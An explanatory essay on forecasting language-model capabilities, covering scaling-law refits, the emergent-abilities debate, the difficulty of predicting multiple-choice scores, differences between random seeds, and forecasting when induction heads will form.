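Training a model with N parameters on D tokens of text takes about 6ND arithmetic operations. By this estimate, Gopher and Chinchilla required roughly the same compute. Hoffmann's team had concluded from the smaller runs that Gopher was too large for the amount of text it was trained on, and trained Chinchilla to test this. The two models' losses differed by only 0.03, but on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.5% of the questions correctly and Gopher about 60%.

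The original constants were wrong because the program that fitted them stopped too early and the paper rounded the results. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 raised the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset. The faulty formula implied training on about 70 tokens per parameter, while the corrected one implies about 20, the ratio used to train Chinchilla. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that margins of error as narrow as the paper's would have required about 600,000 training runs.

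The estimated floor also rose, from 1.69 to 1.82. Nobody can observe the floor directly, and it makes up most of a large model's loss, so an error in it matters more the further a forecast extends. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula's predictions got worse as the gap in compute grew between the models used to fit it and the models being predicted. Loss is therefore predictable mainly for models that don't use far more compute than those already trained.

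### Smooth loss and sudden abilities

Ganguli and colleagues argued in 2022 that the loss of large models is predictable but their specific abilities are not. Their clearest example is GPT-3's addition of three-digit numbers. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters gave the right answer less than 1% of the time. The version with 13 billion parameters was right 8% of the time, and the one with 175 billion was right 80% of the time. Someone who had tested only the small versions would have had little reason to expect this improvement.

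A model can gain an ability suddenly while its loss falls smoothly, because the loss is an average over all kinds of text. Suppose one token in a million is a digit in the answer to a sum. If the probability a model gives the correct digit rises from 0.1, which is a random guess, to 0.98, its loss on these tokens falls from 2.30 to 0.02. This lowers its overall loss by only about 0.000002, too little to notice on a chart. Ganguli and colleagues compare this with the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than the conditions on a particular day.

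Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of such cases. They called an ability emergent if only the larger models had it. In practice, this meant that scores stayed near the level of guessing up to a certain size and then rose well above it. Some of their examples are:

| Ability | Model | Parameters when it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Adding three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion |
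| Adding four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| Benefiting from writing out the steps of a maths problem | LaMDA | 68 billion |
| Judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion |

GPT-3 did no better than guessing on the last of these, a test called Word in Context, when its prompt contained one solved example. Its developers suggested that the cause might be its architecture or its training objective, since it predicts each word only from those before it. They proposed training a model of similar size that reads in both directions. Google's PaLM did not make that change, and its version with 62 billion parameters was still near chance, but the one with 540 billion was clearly above it. More scale was enough to overcome what experts had thought might be a limit of the method.

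The sizes in the table depend partly on how the models were built and trained. Wei and colleagues note that better training data can lower the size an ability requires. They also describe an experiment that taught models to follow instructions by fine-tuning them on many tasks. This made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks and helped only much larger ones, but another team soon got the same benefit in smaller models with a different architecture.

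### The effect of all-or-nothing scoring

Wei's team noticed that strict scoring might hide gradual progress. On six of the tasks, the loss on the correct answer was improving in small models while their scores were still near chance. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) made this central to their explanation in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, arguing that most of the reported jumps come from how researchers score the answers.

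Suppose an answer has five tokens and counts as correct only if all five are right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and the tokens are independent, then

exact answers = p⁵

| Probability of getting each token right | Average number of correct tokens | Exact answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.5 | 3% |
| 0.90 | 4.5 | 59% |
| 0.98 | 4.9 | 90% |

The model in the first row already looks halfway to full accuracy when scored by correct tokens, but almost incapable when scored by exact answers. The paper acknowledges that the tokens of a real answer are not independent, but the formula reproduces the general shape of the published curves.

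A second cause, according to the paper, is that many tests are too small. A model that is right once in 1,000 attempts will usually score zero on a test with 100 questions. Schaeffer and his co-authors gave the GPT-3 family more questions on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones, and every model scored above chance. When they scored each answer by the number of changes needed to correct it, instead of by whether it was exactly right, performance improved smoothly with model size.

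They also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks that supplied many of Wei's examples. Its tasks use 39 preferred scoring methods, but the jumps Wei had identified appeared under only four of them. More than 92% appeared under just two, exact matching and multiple-choice grading, neither of which gives partial credit. The team also produced apparent jumps in image networks, where none had been reported, by deliberately choosing strict scoring methods.

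This explains much of GPT-3's results on addition. If a sum has three digits and the model gets each one right independently, the scores of under 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to per-digit accuracies of less than 22%, 43% and 93%. Guessing would give 10%. Progress is much more gradual by this measure, and a developer who had tracked accuracy on individual digits could have anticipated it.

The jump in exact answers is still real for anyone using the model, because a sum with one wrong digit is useless and a program with one wrong character may not run. The argument undermines the idea that such jumps are unforeseeable in principle. To foresee one, however, a developer has to choose a measure that shows progress early and know how it translates into the score that matters.

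### Jumps that survive smoother measures

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found that some jumps remain even when the scoring is changed. They trained more than 30 models of different sizes on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and compared each model's abilities with its loss instead of its size. On eight of twelve tests, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four (two broad exams and two sets of maths problems), scores stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2 and then began to rise.

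For the two exams, the team also measured the probability that the models gave to the correct option, which can change gradually. This probability stayed flat and then rose at the same point. But the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options, started to improve before the threshold. That seems to support the mirage explanation.

Du and colleagues reply that a model's Brier score can improve without the model getting better at the task. On questions with four options, for example, a model that puts all its confidence in one option at random has an average Brier score of 1.5, while a model that gives every option a probability of 0.25 has a score of 0.75. The second model has the better (lower) score, but it is still no more accurate than chance.

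A developer who knew the loss threshold of 2.2 in advance could use the scaling law to find the combinations of model size and data that reach it. But Du's team found the threshold only by training models that crossed it. It also depends on the training text and how the tokenizer splits that text, so it doesn't carry over to other models.

Other evidence for real jumps comes from small transformers. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer can't solve unless it has a minimum number of layers, no matter how generous the scoring is. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures, including the length of the words a model produces and the size of its vocabulary.

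Part of the dispute is about definitions. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) asks whether an ability still counts as emergent if it appears suddenly by one measure and gradually by another. On the evidence, strict scoring produced many of the jumps on Wei's list, but some abilities do seem to have a threshold, either in loss or in the number of layers.

### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast

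A smooth curve is also not necessarily predictable. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) followed the scores of five model families on twelve multiple-choice tests, question by question. They started with the logarithm of the probability of the correct answer, the quantity closest to the training loss, and tracked what happened at each step of turning it into a score.

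On a set of difficult science questions, this logarithm rose reliably with compute, with a correlation above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. The next step compares the correct answer only with the other listed options, and it reduced that share to about 40%. Scoring the result as right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

A model's score on multiple-choice questions depends partly on the probabilities it gives the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a four-option question a probability of 0.4. If each wrong option gets 0.2, the model answers correctly. If one wrong option gets the whole remaining 0.6, it answers incorrectly. Someone could therefore forecast the 0.4 exactly and still be wrong about the score.

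These effects don't cancel out over many questions, because the score depends on which wrong option gains probability, not on their average. A developer would therefore have to forecast the probability of every wrong option separately. The study found that these probabilities grow somewhat regularly with compute, but they varied by several orders of magnitude for the same probability of the right answer.

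The 2023 paper, which has the same first author as the later study, suggested replacing right-or-wrong grading with the Brier score. This smoothed out many jumps, but in the later study the Brier score was almost as hard to forecast as accuracy, because both depend on how much probability the model gives the wrong options.

### Forecasts from smaller models

The best-known forecast of training loss is OpenAI's for GPT-4. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI fitted a curve to the losses of smaller models on its internal code, and the curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss. OpenAI also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks checked by running tests. It recorded these predictions before training ended, which makes them much stronger evidence than a curve drawn afterwards.

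The coding forecast left out the 15 hardest problems and grouped the rest by difficulty. The report shows the result for the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. The method extrapolates from smaller models' success rates, so it requires those models to solve a problem at least occasionally. It therefore can't forecast abilities that smaller models entirely lack, which are the ones most likely to surprise people.

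OpenAI reported another exception. In a task called Hindsight Neglect, a model has to judge whether a bet was sensible given the odds, even if it turned out badly. Earlier models did worse at this as they got larger. GPT-4 did well, although extending the trend would have predicted that it would do even worse.

Later work has roughly estimated how far such forecasts can reach. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) tested how well smaller models could be used to predict how often a larger model would solve the problems in a benchmark. The predictions were useful if the smaller models had at least about a hundredth of the larger model's compute. When all of them had less, the errors grew and the fitted constants became unreliable.

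Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed 46 tasks from an earlier study that had presented smooth relationships between loss and ability as dependable. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the others, scores fell with scale, rose and then fell, jumped, varied too much to give a clear trend, or showed no trend. The earlier study had found that averages over many tasks were easier to predict. The protein models showed a similar pattern, since their average accuracy followed their perplexity while their accuracy on individual proteins improved at irregular points.

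The same task can also show different trends in different studies. Lourie's team compared ten tasks that two research groups had both used, and the trends differed clearly for three of them. On one test of common sense, for which the groups had used different numbers of answer options, scores rose smoothly in one study but went up and down in the other. On another test, one study had covered too narrow a range of losses to show a trend.

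The 39% figure comes from one collection of models and tasks, so it isn't the probability that any future forecast will succeed. Lourie and colleagues also allow that better methods might make more tasks predictable. But the tasks included popular benchmarks, so a developer can't assume a curve that works for one ability will work for another.

### Equal loss and equal ability

In Du's experiments, models of different sizes that had reached the same loss on the same data got about the same scores on all twelve tests. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) tested much more widely whether models with the same loss have the same abilities, using over 6,000 saved versions of models from different stages of training.

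They varied one thing at a time and checked whether the relationship between the loss on general text and the loss on test questions changed. Changing the size of the model or the settings of the training program made little or no difference, and replacing a transformer with Mamba, an architecture that doesn't use attention, made very little. Changing the training data shifted the relationship a lot, and even removing duplicate documents from a dataset shifted it slightly.

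The study measured ability by the loss on the correct answers rather than by the number of questions a model got right. On one science test, the Mamba model's loss followed the curve closely, but its accuracy never rose above chance. The study therefore shows that models with equal loss on the same data make very similar predictions, which is somewhat weaker than showing that they perform equally well on every task.

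Still, the result fits the earlier cases. CLIP's accuracy on birds and flowers depended on which photographs its developers collected, though its average accuracy barely changed. Training loss measures how well a model predicts its training data overall, and the abilities that involves depend on what the data contain.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, used this link to ask how small an experiment can be and still give useful results about larger models. Earlier researchers had concluded that scaling laws break down below about 100 million parameters. The team found that they hold down to 4 million, but only if researchers very carefully choose the hyperparameters, which are training settings such as the size of each adjustment to the parameters. Models with 4 million parameters train in under an hour on one graphics card.

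The team fitted the formula to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on larger ones, up to 268 million. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they found no reliable law. With 64 combinations the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Small models need this search because few combinations suit them. Only 7.9% of combinations came close to the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

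Even with careful tuning, forecasts far beyond the tested sizes were unreliable. When the researchers fitted the law to different samples of runs, the curves agreed near the data but then spread apart, mostly because each gave a different estimate of the loss floor. The researchers therefore recommend using small experiments to compare two designs, not to predict the exact loss of a huge model. In a trial, this approach recovered a known conclusion about where to place one component of a transformer. The field had originally taken nearly three years to reach that conclusion.

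The method works only if the training data stay the same, because when the data change, a lower loss doesn't necessarily mean better abilities. A developer can therefore use cheap experiments to choose an architecture without knowing what the finished model will be able to do, but can't choose its training text the same way.

### Human forecasts and their outcomes

Human forecasters can account for things that fitted curves leave out, such as new techniques and growing budgets. In August 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict future scores on several AI benchmarks, including MATH, a set of problems from high-school mathematics competitions. The best model then scored 6.9% on MATH. The forecasters expected 12.7% by the end of June 2022 and about 52% by 2025. Steinhardt was surprised that they expected such fast progress.

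Google's Minerva reached 50.3% by June 2022. The forecasters had expected roughly that score, but not until 2025. They also underestimated progress on MMLU, expecting 57.1% by June 2022, while Hoffmann and colleagues had reached 67.5% with Chinchilla. But they were too optimistic about a third benchmark, which tests whether a network can recognise images altered to fool it.

A perfect forecast of PaLM's loss would not have revealed the techniques people later used to get the MATH result. Minerva, a version of PaLM with further training on mathematical text, wrote out its reasoning before answering. It also produced many solutions to each problem and chose the most common answer. With a single solution per problem, it scored 33.6%. Researchers published the technique of prompting models to write out their reasoning, and then the voting technique, only after the forecasters had made their predictions.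 Neither technique changes the model's parameters, so neither affects its loss.

Forecasters also underestimated the chance that an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. In 2021 the AI researcher Paul Christiano gave an 8% chance of this happening by the end of 2025, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expected more sudden progress, gave at least 16%. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, specialists in the field gave an average of 8.6%. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record on other questions, gave 2.3%. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, enough for gold.

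One event can't show that an 8% forecast was unreasonable, since events with an 8% chance sometimes happen. By the formula for comparing explanations, the result favours Yudkowsky's forecast over Christiano's by a factor of only two, and the specialists' over the superforecasters' by a factor of almost four. But the tournament's participants had also underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU, and several errors in the same direction are harder to attribute to chance.

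In the tournament, specialists had typically expected olympiad gold around 2030 and superforecasters around 2035. By late 2026, models had gone well beyond school competitions and proved conjectures that had been open for decades. Even trends measured on recent models did not last long, as the AI Security Institute found with hacking skills.

All these forecasts concerned abilities that someone had already named and found a way to measure. Forecasters could give a number for MATH because the test existed and earlier models had been scored on it. An ability that nobody has named has no test and no scores from smaller models, so there is no curve to extrapolate. CLIP's developers could have used a scaling law to predict how well a larger model would match pictures with captions, but it would not have given them a reason to check whether the model could read.

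## Why identical training runs gain an ability at different times

Two training runs that differ only in their random seed can reach almost the same loss, yet produce one model that can do a task and another that can't. Scaling laws can't predict this difference because they give the same loss for both runs. Researchers have therefore looked inside models to see what changes when an ability appears, and some have used what they found to forecast when it will appear.

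### Two attention heads that continue a repeated sequence

The best-understood case is induction heads, the attention heads behind part of in-context learning. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) tracks the formation of these heads in 34 transformers. An induction head needs another head in an earlier layer to work.

Suppose a story mentions an invented village named Velmar, which the tokenizer splits into "Vel" and "mar". When "Vel" appears a second time, the two heads complete the name in three steps:

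1. In an early layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies information about the token there. The numbers at the first "mar" now contain a mark for "comes after 'Vel'".
2. In a later layer, the induction head's query at the second "Vel" matches keys that contain this mark, so most of its attention goes to the first "mar".
3. The induction head copies the token it attends to, which raises the probability that the model gives to "mar" as the next token.

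The same heads can continue a string of random tokens, because they match tokens instead of recalling stored phrases. They can also make some predictions worse. In the first paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, "Mrs Dursley" appears twice before "Mrs Potter". Once the heads had formed, the model got much better at completing "Durs" with "leys" but worse at predicting "Potter".

The induction heads formed abruptly, after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. Olsson and colleagues measured how much a model benefits from context by comparing its loss on the 500th token of a passage with its loss on the 50th. The difference grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 during this window, then stayed there. One-layer models never formed induction heads, because an induction head needs the output of a head in an earlier layer. When the team changed the architecture so that each key could include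 information about the previous token, one-layer models improved too.

In small attention-only models, switching off the induction heads removed almost all the benefit of context. For large models, the main evidence that these heads produce most of that benefit is that the heads and the benefit appear at the same time in training.

The ability may appear abruptly because neither head is much use alone, so training has little to reinforce until both begin to work. *The Kinetics of Training* (Dong, 2026) tested this with seven abilities in models from Pythia, a family of openly available language models. Removing one necessary part left a median of 17% of the ability, while removing a random head left all of it. If every part contributed its own share, at least half of the ability should have remained.

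### Runs that succeed and runs that fail

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, with 200 seeds at each model size. At many sizes the runs split into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly couldn't. The share of runs that succeeded rose gradually with size, but the most common score jumped.

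An invented example shows how this can produce an apparent jump. Suppose a successful run scores 90% and a failed run scores 5%, and the share of successes rises steadily over five model sizes. Two teams each train one model per size:

| Model size | Share of runs that succeed | Average over many runs | Team A's run | Team B's run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 13.5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 30% | 30.5% | 5% | 90% |
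| 3 | 50% | 47.5% | 5% | 90% |
| 4 | 70% | 64.5% | 90% | 90% |
| 5 | 90% | 81.5% | 90% | 90% |

Both teams would report a sudden jump, but at different model sizes, even though the average score rises smoothly. With these numbers, a team that trains one model per size has a 57% chance of seeing a single clean jump and a 41% chance of seeing the score fall at least once as the models get larger.

However, the first successful runs appeared abruptly as model size increased. For example, no run succeeded with two layers, but some did with three. The smallest size that worked was well below the size at which most runs succeeded, so a team that did only one run per size could easily overestimate how large a model has to be.

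The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues scored each answer by the loss on its worst-predicted token, a measure that can change gradually, so strict scoring doesn't explain them. The split can also explain why some scores get worse as models grow. On a counting task, successful runs kept improving as the models got wider, but average accuracy fell and then rose because the share of successful runs did the same.

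In another experiment, models from different runs learned different rules for turning statements into questions. For example, "The cat that can't climb can jump" should become "Can the cat that can't climb jump?", but a model that moves the first auxiliary verb would produce "Can't the cat that climb can jump?" The training questions fitted both this rule and the correct one. Out of 80 runs with six-layer models, most chose the correct verb in all the test sentences, but some chose it in none. A test on sentences like those in training would not have revealed the difference.

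Training a large language model 80 times would be too expensive, so the team imitated it with Qwen2.5, a family of open models. They randomised the last attention layer and the output layer of the 0.5-billion-parameter version with 80 different seeds, then trained each copy on news articles mixed with questions from the MMLU exam. When exam questions made up 5% of the mixture, most copies scored near zero because they didn't answer in the required format. At 10%, some copies scored near zero and the rest scored at or above the 25% expected from guessing. Above 20%, all the copies scored about 25% or higher. Every copy of the 1.5-billion-parameter version reached that level with only 10% exam questions.

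More data of the right kind thus improved the odds of success, as did a larger model. But the copies mainly learned to answer in the right format, which is much less than knowing the answers.

Average scores can hide this kind of variation. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine new seeds each. Including the originals, there were 50 runs. Average accuracy was similar across seeds except in two runs, whose loss had also spiked during training. But agreement between seeds on individual multiple-choice questions was only about halfway between chance and perfect.

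### Attention patterns as the bottleneck

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses these 50 runs to study what changes in a model when it gains an ability. In one task, the prompt contains the numbers from 1 to 9 and then from 1 to 8, and the model has to continue with 9. All ten runs at each of the two largest sizes learned this, but some runs of the smaller models never did. Runs of the same size learned it at very different times, and larger models learned it earlier on average.

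The probability of the correct token stayed very low, then jumped between two consecutive checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). At the same time, some attention heads changed from spreading their attention almost evenly to attending to the previous token or the token the model had to copy.

To test whether these patterns caused the jump, the team gave the prompt to the last checkpoint before it. They replaced each head's attention weights in turn with those from the next checkpoint, leaving everything else unchanged, and measured the effect on the correct answer. They then replaced the weights of the 16 most influential heads together. This recovered most of the later checkpoint's performance, so the rest of the earlier network could already produce the answer once these heads attended to the right places. The result was similar for three other tasks, including completing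 a pattern and working out which of two people in a sentence received something.

Baherwani and colleagues used a single prompt for each task because different prompts for the same task began to work at different times. When they compared prompts for copying in the 410-million-parameter models, the sets of influential heads overlapped by 23% on average, compared with 5% for random sets. What researchers count as one ability may therefore have several parts that models learn at different times.

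The team then used artificial tasks to study why the patterns are hard to learn. In one, the model receives 16 bits and has to predict 16 more, each determined by whether three particular input bits contain an odd number of ones. There are 560 ways to choose three bits from 16, and the model has to find the right three for every output. Its loss stayed flat for long periods and then dropped each time it found another set. When the researchers biased the attention scores towards the correct bits, the model learned the whole task almost immediately.

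Longer inputs made the search much harder. With 32 bits, the model almost always failed to learn the task within 10,000 steps unless each output depended on a single bit or on all of them. Adding attention heads helped, perhaps because each head is another chance to find a useful pattern. This would also explain why larger language models gain abilities earlier and more reliably.

### The order in which skills appear

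The point in training when a skill appears varies, but the order in which skills appear may be more stable. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested 91 short tasks on checkpoints from four model families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. They recorded when each model first reached 80% accuracy on each task. Copying and simple questions about whom a pronoun refers to came early, followed by changes such as capitalizing letters and forming plurals, and then translation. The order in which tasks reached 80% accuracy had an average rank correlation of 0.81 across 45 pairs of models.

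Some of the tasks combined two or more others, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING", which requires both the "-ing" form and capitals. The combination usually appeared no earlier than its parts (54 of 76 cases), but it came before one of them in 19 cases and before both in three.

The result also depends on using a fixed level of accuracy. The orders agreed much less when the team instead recorded how long each model took to reach a given fraction of its own best score. A weak model can reach half of its best score early without being able to do the task.

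Liu and colleagues also estimated the learning curves of combined tasks without using those tasks' scores. They represented each task by the model's internal activations while it did the task, and assumed that tasks with similar representations have similar learning curves. The estimates explained between 68% and 84% of the variation, depending on the model. But the representations came only from prompts the model had answered correctly, so the method reconstructs how a model learned something it can already do and does not forecast abilities it still lacks.

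### Predicting the date from the training settings

For induction heads, researchers can estimate the date before training starts. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fitted the formula

steps ≈ 574,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

where B is the number of sequences in each training batch and C is the number of tokens in each sequence. With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, the heads should begin to form after about 2,800 steps. Doubling the batch would reduce the number of steps by 23%, but the model would have read 55% more text by then. The correlation between predicted and observed amounts of text was 0.986 for models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and the size of the model made no significant difference.

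The training data determine whether induction heads form at all. Aoyama and colleagues generated artificial texts in which they controlled how often a word was repeated and how often the same word followed it again. When 10% of the tokens were repeated words, induction heads formed if the same word followed again at least 30% of the time, but not if it followed 20% of the time or less. This is consistent with the finding by Chan's team that bursts of rare items encourage learning from the prompt.

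The formula gives the same date for every seed. When the team repeated six of the settings with three seeds each, the dates differed little, so induction heads may form at more consistent times than the abilities Baherwani's team studied. Forecasting the remaining differences requires observing each run during training.

### Forecasting from an earlier part of the mechanism

The induction head depends on the previous-token head, so seeing the previous-token head form might give advance warning of induction. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) tested this on two-layer transformers trained on an artificial language. Thirty runs that differed only in their random seed gained induction between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The rank correlation between when the previous-token head formed and when induction appeared was 0.977, and the median warning was 975 steps, or about 15% of the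 time it took to gain the ability.

A rule based on training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning, so it mostly detected the change as it happened. Guessing the middle of the range, 6,525 steps, would have been off by at most 875 steps. But Howe used 15 runs to set a range only 300 steps wide, and it contained the actual step of the change in all 15 of the other runs.

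Howe also trained models that could not learn induction, because their data had no repetitions or because they had only one layer. None of these caused a false alarm. But false alarms were easy to avoid in the first artificial language, because a previous-token head had no use in it except in induction. To try to cause them, Howe designed another language, in which the previous token helps to predict the next one even without repetition. In ten runs that could not learn induction, the previous-token head formed anyway and caused ten false alarms.

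The refined rule raises an alarm only if the model has also begun to do slightly better on repeated sequences. It gave no false alarms in those ten runs. In ten other runs that did learn induction in the trap language, it perfectly ranked the runs by when they learned it, and the median warning was 1,900 steps.

The length of the warning also depended on the training settings. Halving either the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) or the batch size made it about 2.3 times as long. What stayed roughly constant over 80 runs was the ratio of the two dates:

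date of induction ≈ 1.19 × date of the alarm

If the alarm occurs at step 5,000, induction should therefore appear at about step 5,950. Howe set a range of 1.11 to 1.36 for the ratio, or steps 5,550 to 6,800 in this example, and then trained five new models with a different learning rate. The ratios for all five fell within that range. Nobody has explained why the ratio is about 1.19.

Dong used a similar method on public checkpoints. After fitting a constant to five Pythia models, Dong predicted when induction would appear in six others, with a median error of 5%. The Pythia models share their batch size and sequence length, which weakens this evidence. Howe found that induction appeared after about the same amount of text in all five Pythia models examined, so predicting the same point for every model might have worked nearly as well. OLMo-1B is a better test because its architecture and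 training data are different. Its constant was 1.244, compared with 1.241 for the Pythia models.

*Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026), a mathematical analysis, concludes that copying appears in ordinary attention without any advance signal, which makes its onset "intrinsically unpredictable" from what one can observe. Howe's results are strong evidence against this when one can observe the previous-token head. But the theory may be right about the copying step alone. In Howe's first 30 runs, early improvements in copying did not help predict when the full ability would arrive.

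### Evidence from larger models

Howe's method requires a named ability, a known mechanism with a part that forms early, and a set of comparable runs, including some that can't gain the ability. Induction meets these requirements in small models. Most abilities that worry developers, such as finding security flaws, have no known precursor of this kind.

Some of the findings extend to larger models. The formula for induction heads held for models of up to 7 billion parameters, and the order of skills was similar up to 13 billion. However, Aoyama's team only trained models of up to 350 million parameters and took the larger ones from Pythia. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) compared models with about a billion parameters and found that the timing varied with the data and architecture. None of these results shows how much the seed affects when a large model gains a more complex ability.

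Few studies directly compare seeds in models with more than a billion parameters. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three runs of a 3-billion-parameter model averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 on benchmarks. Their scores on a grammar test varied more, by 1.6 points. Van der Wal and colleagues mention a project that trained ten versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, but its checkpoints are not public.

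Three runs with similar average scores can still differ greatly on a single task, as runs of the smaller Pythia models did. A developer who trains a very large model only once can't tell what share of such runs would gain a given ability. Even if a test finds that the model lacks a dangerous ability, a second run with the same settings could produce a model that has it.
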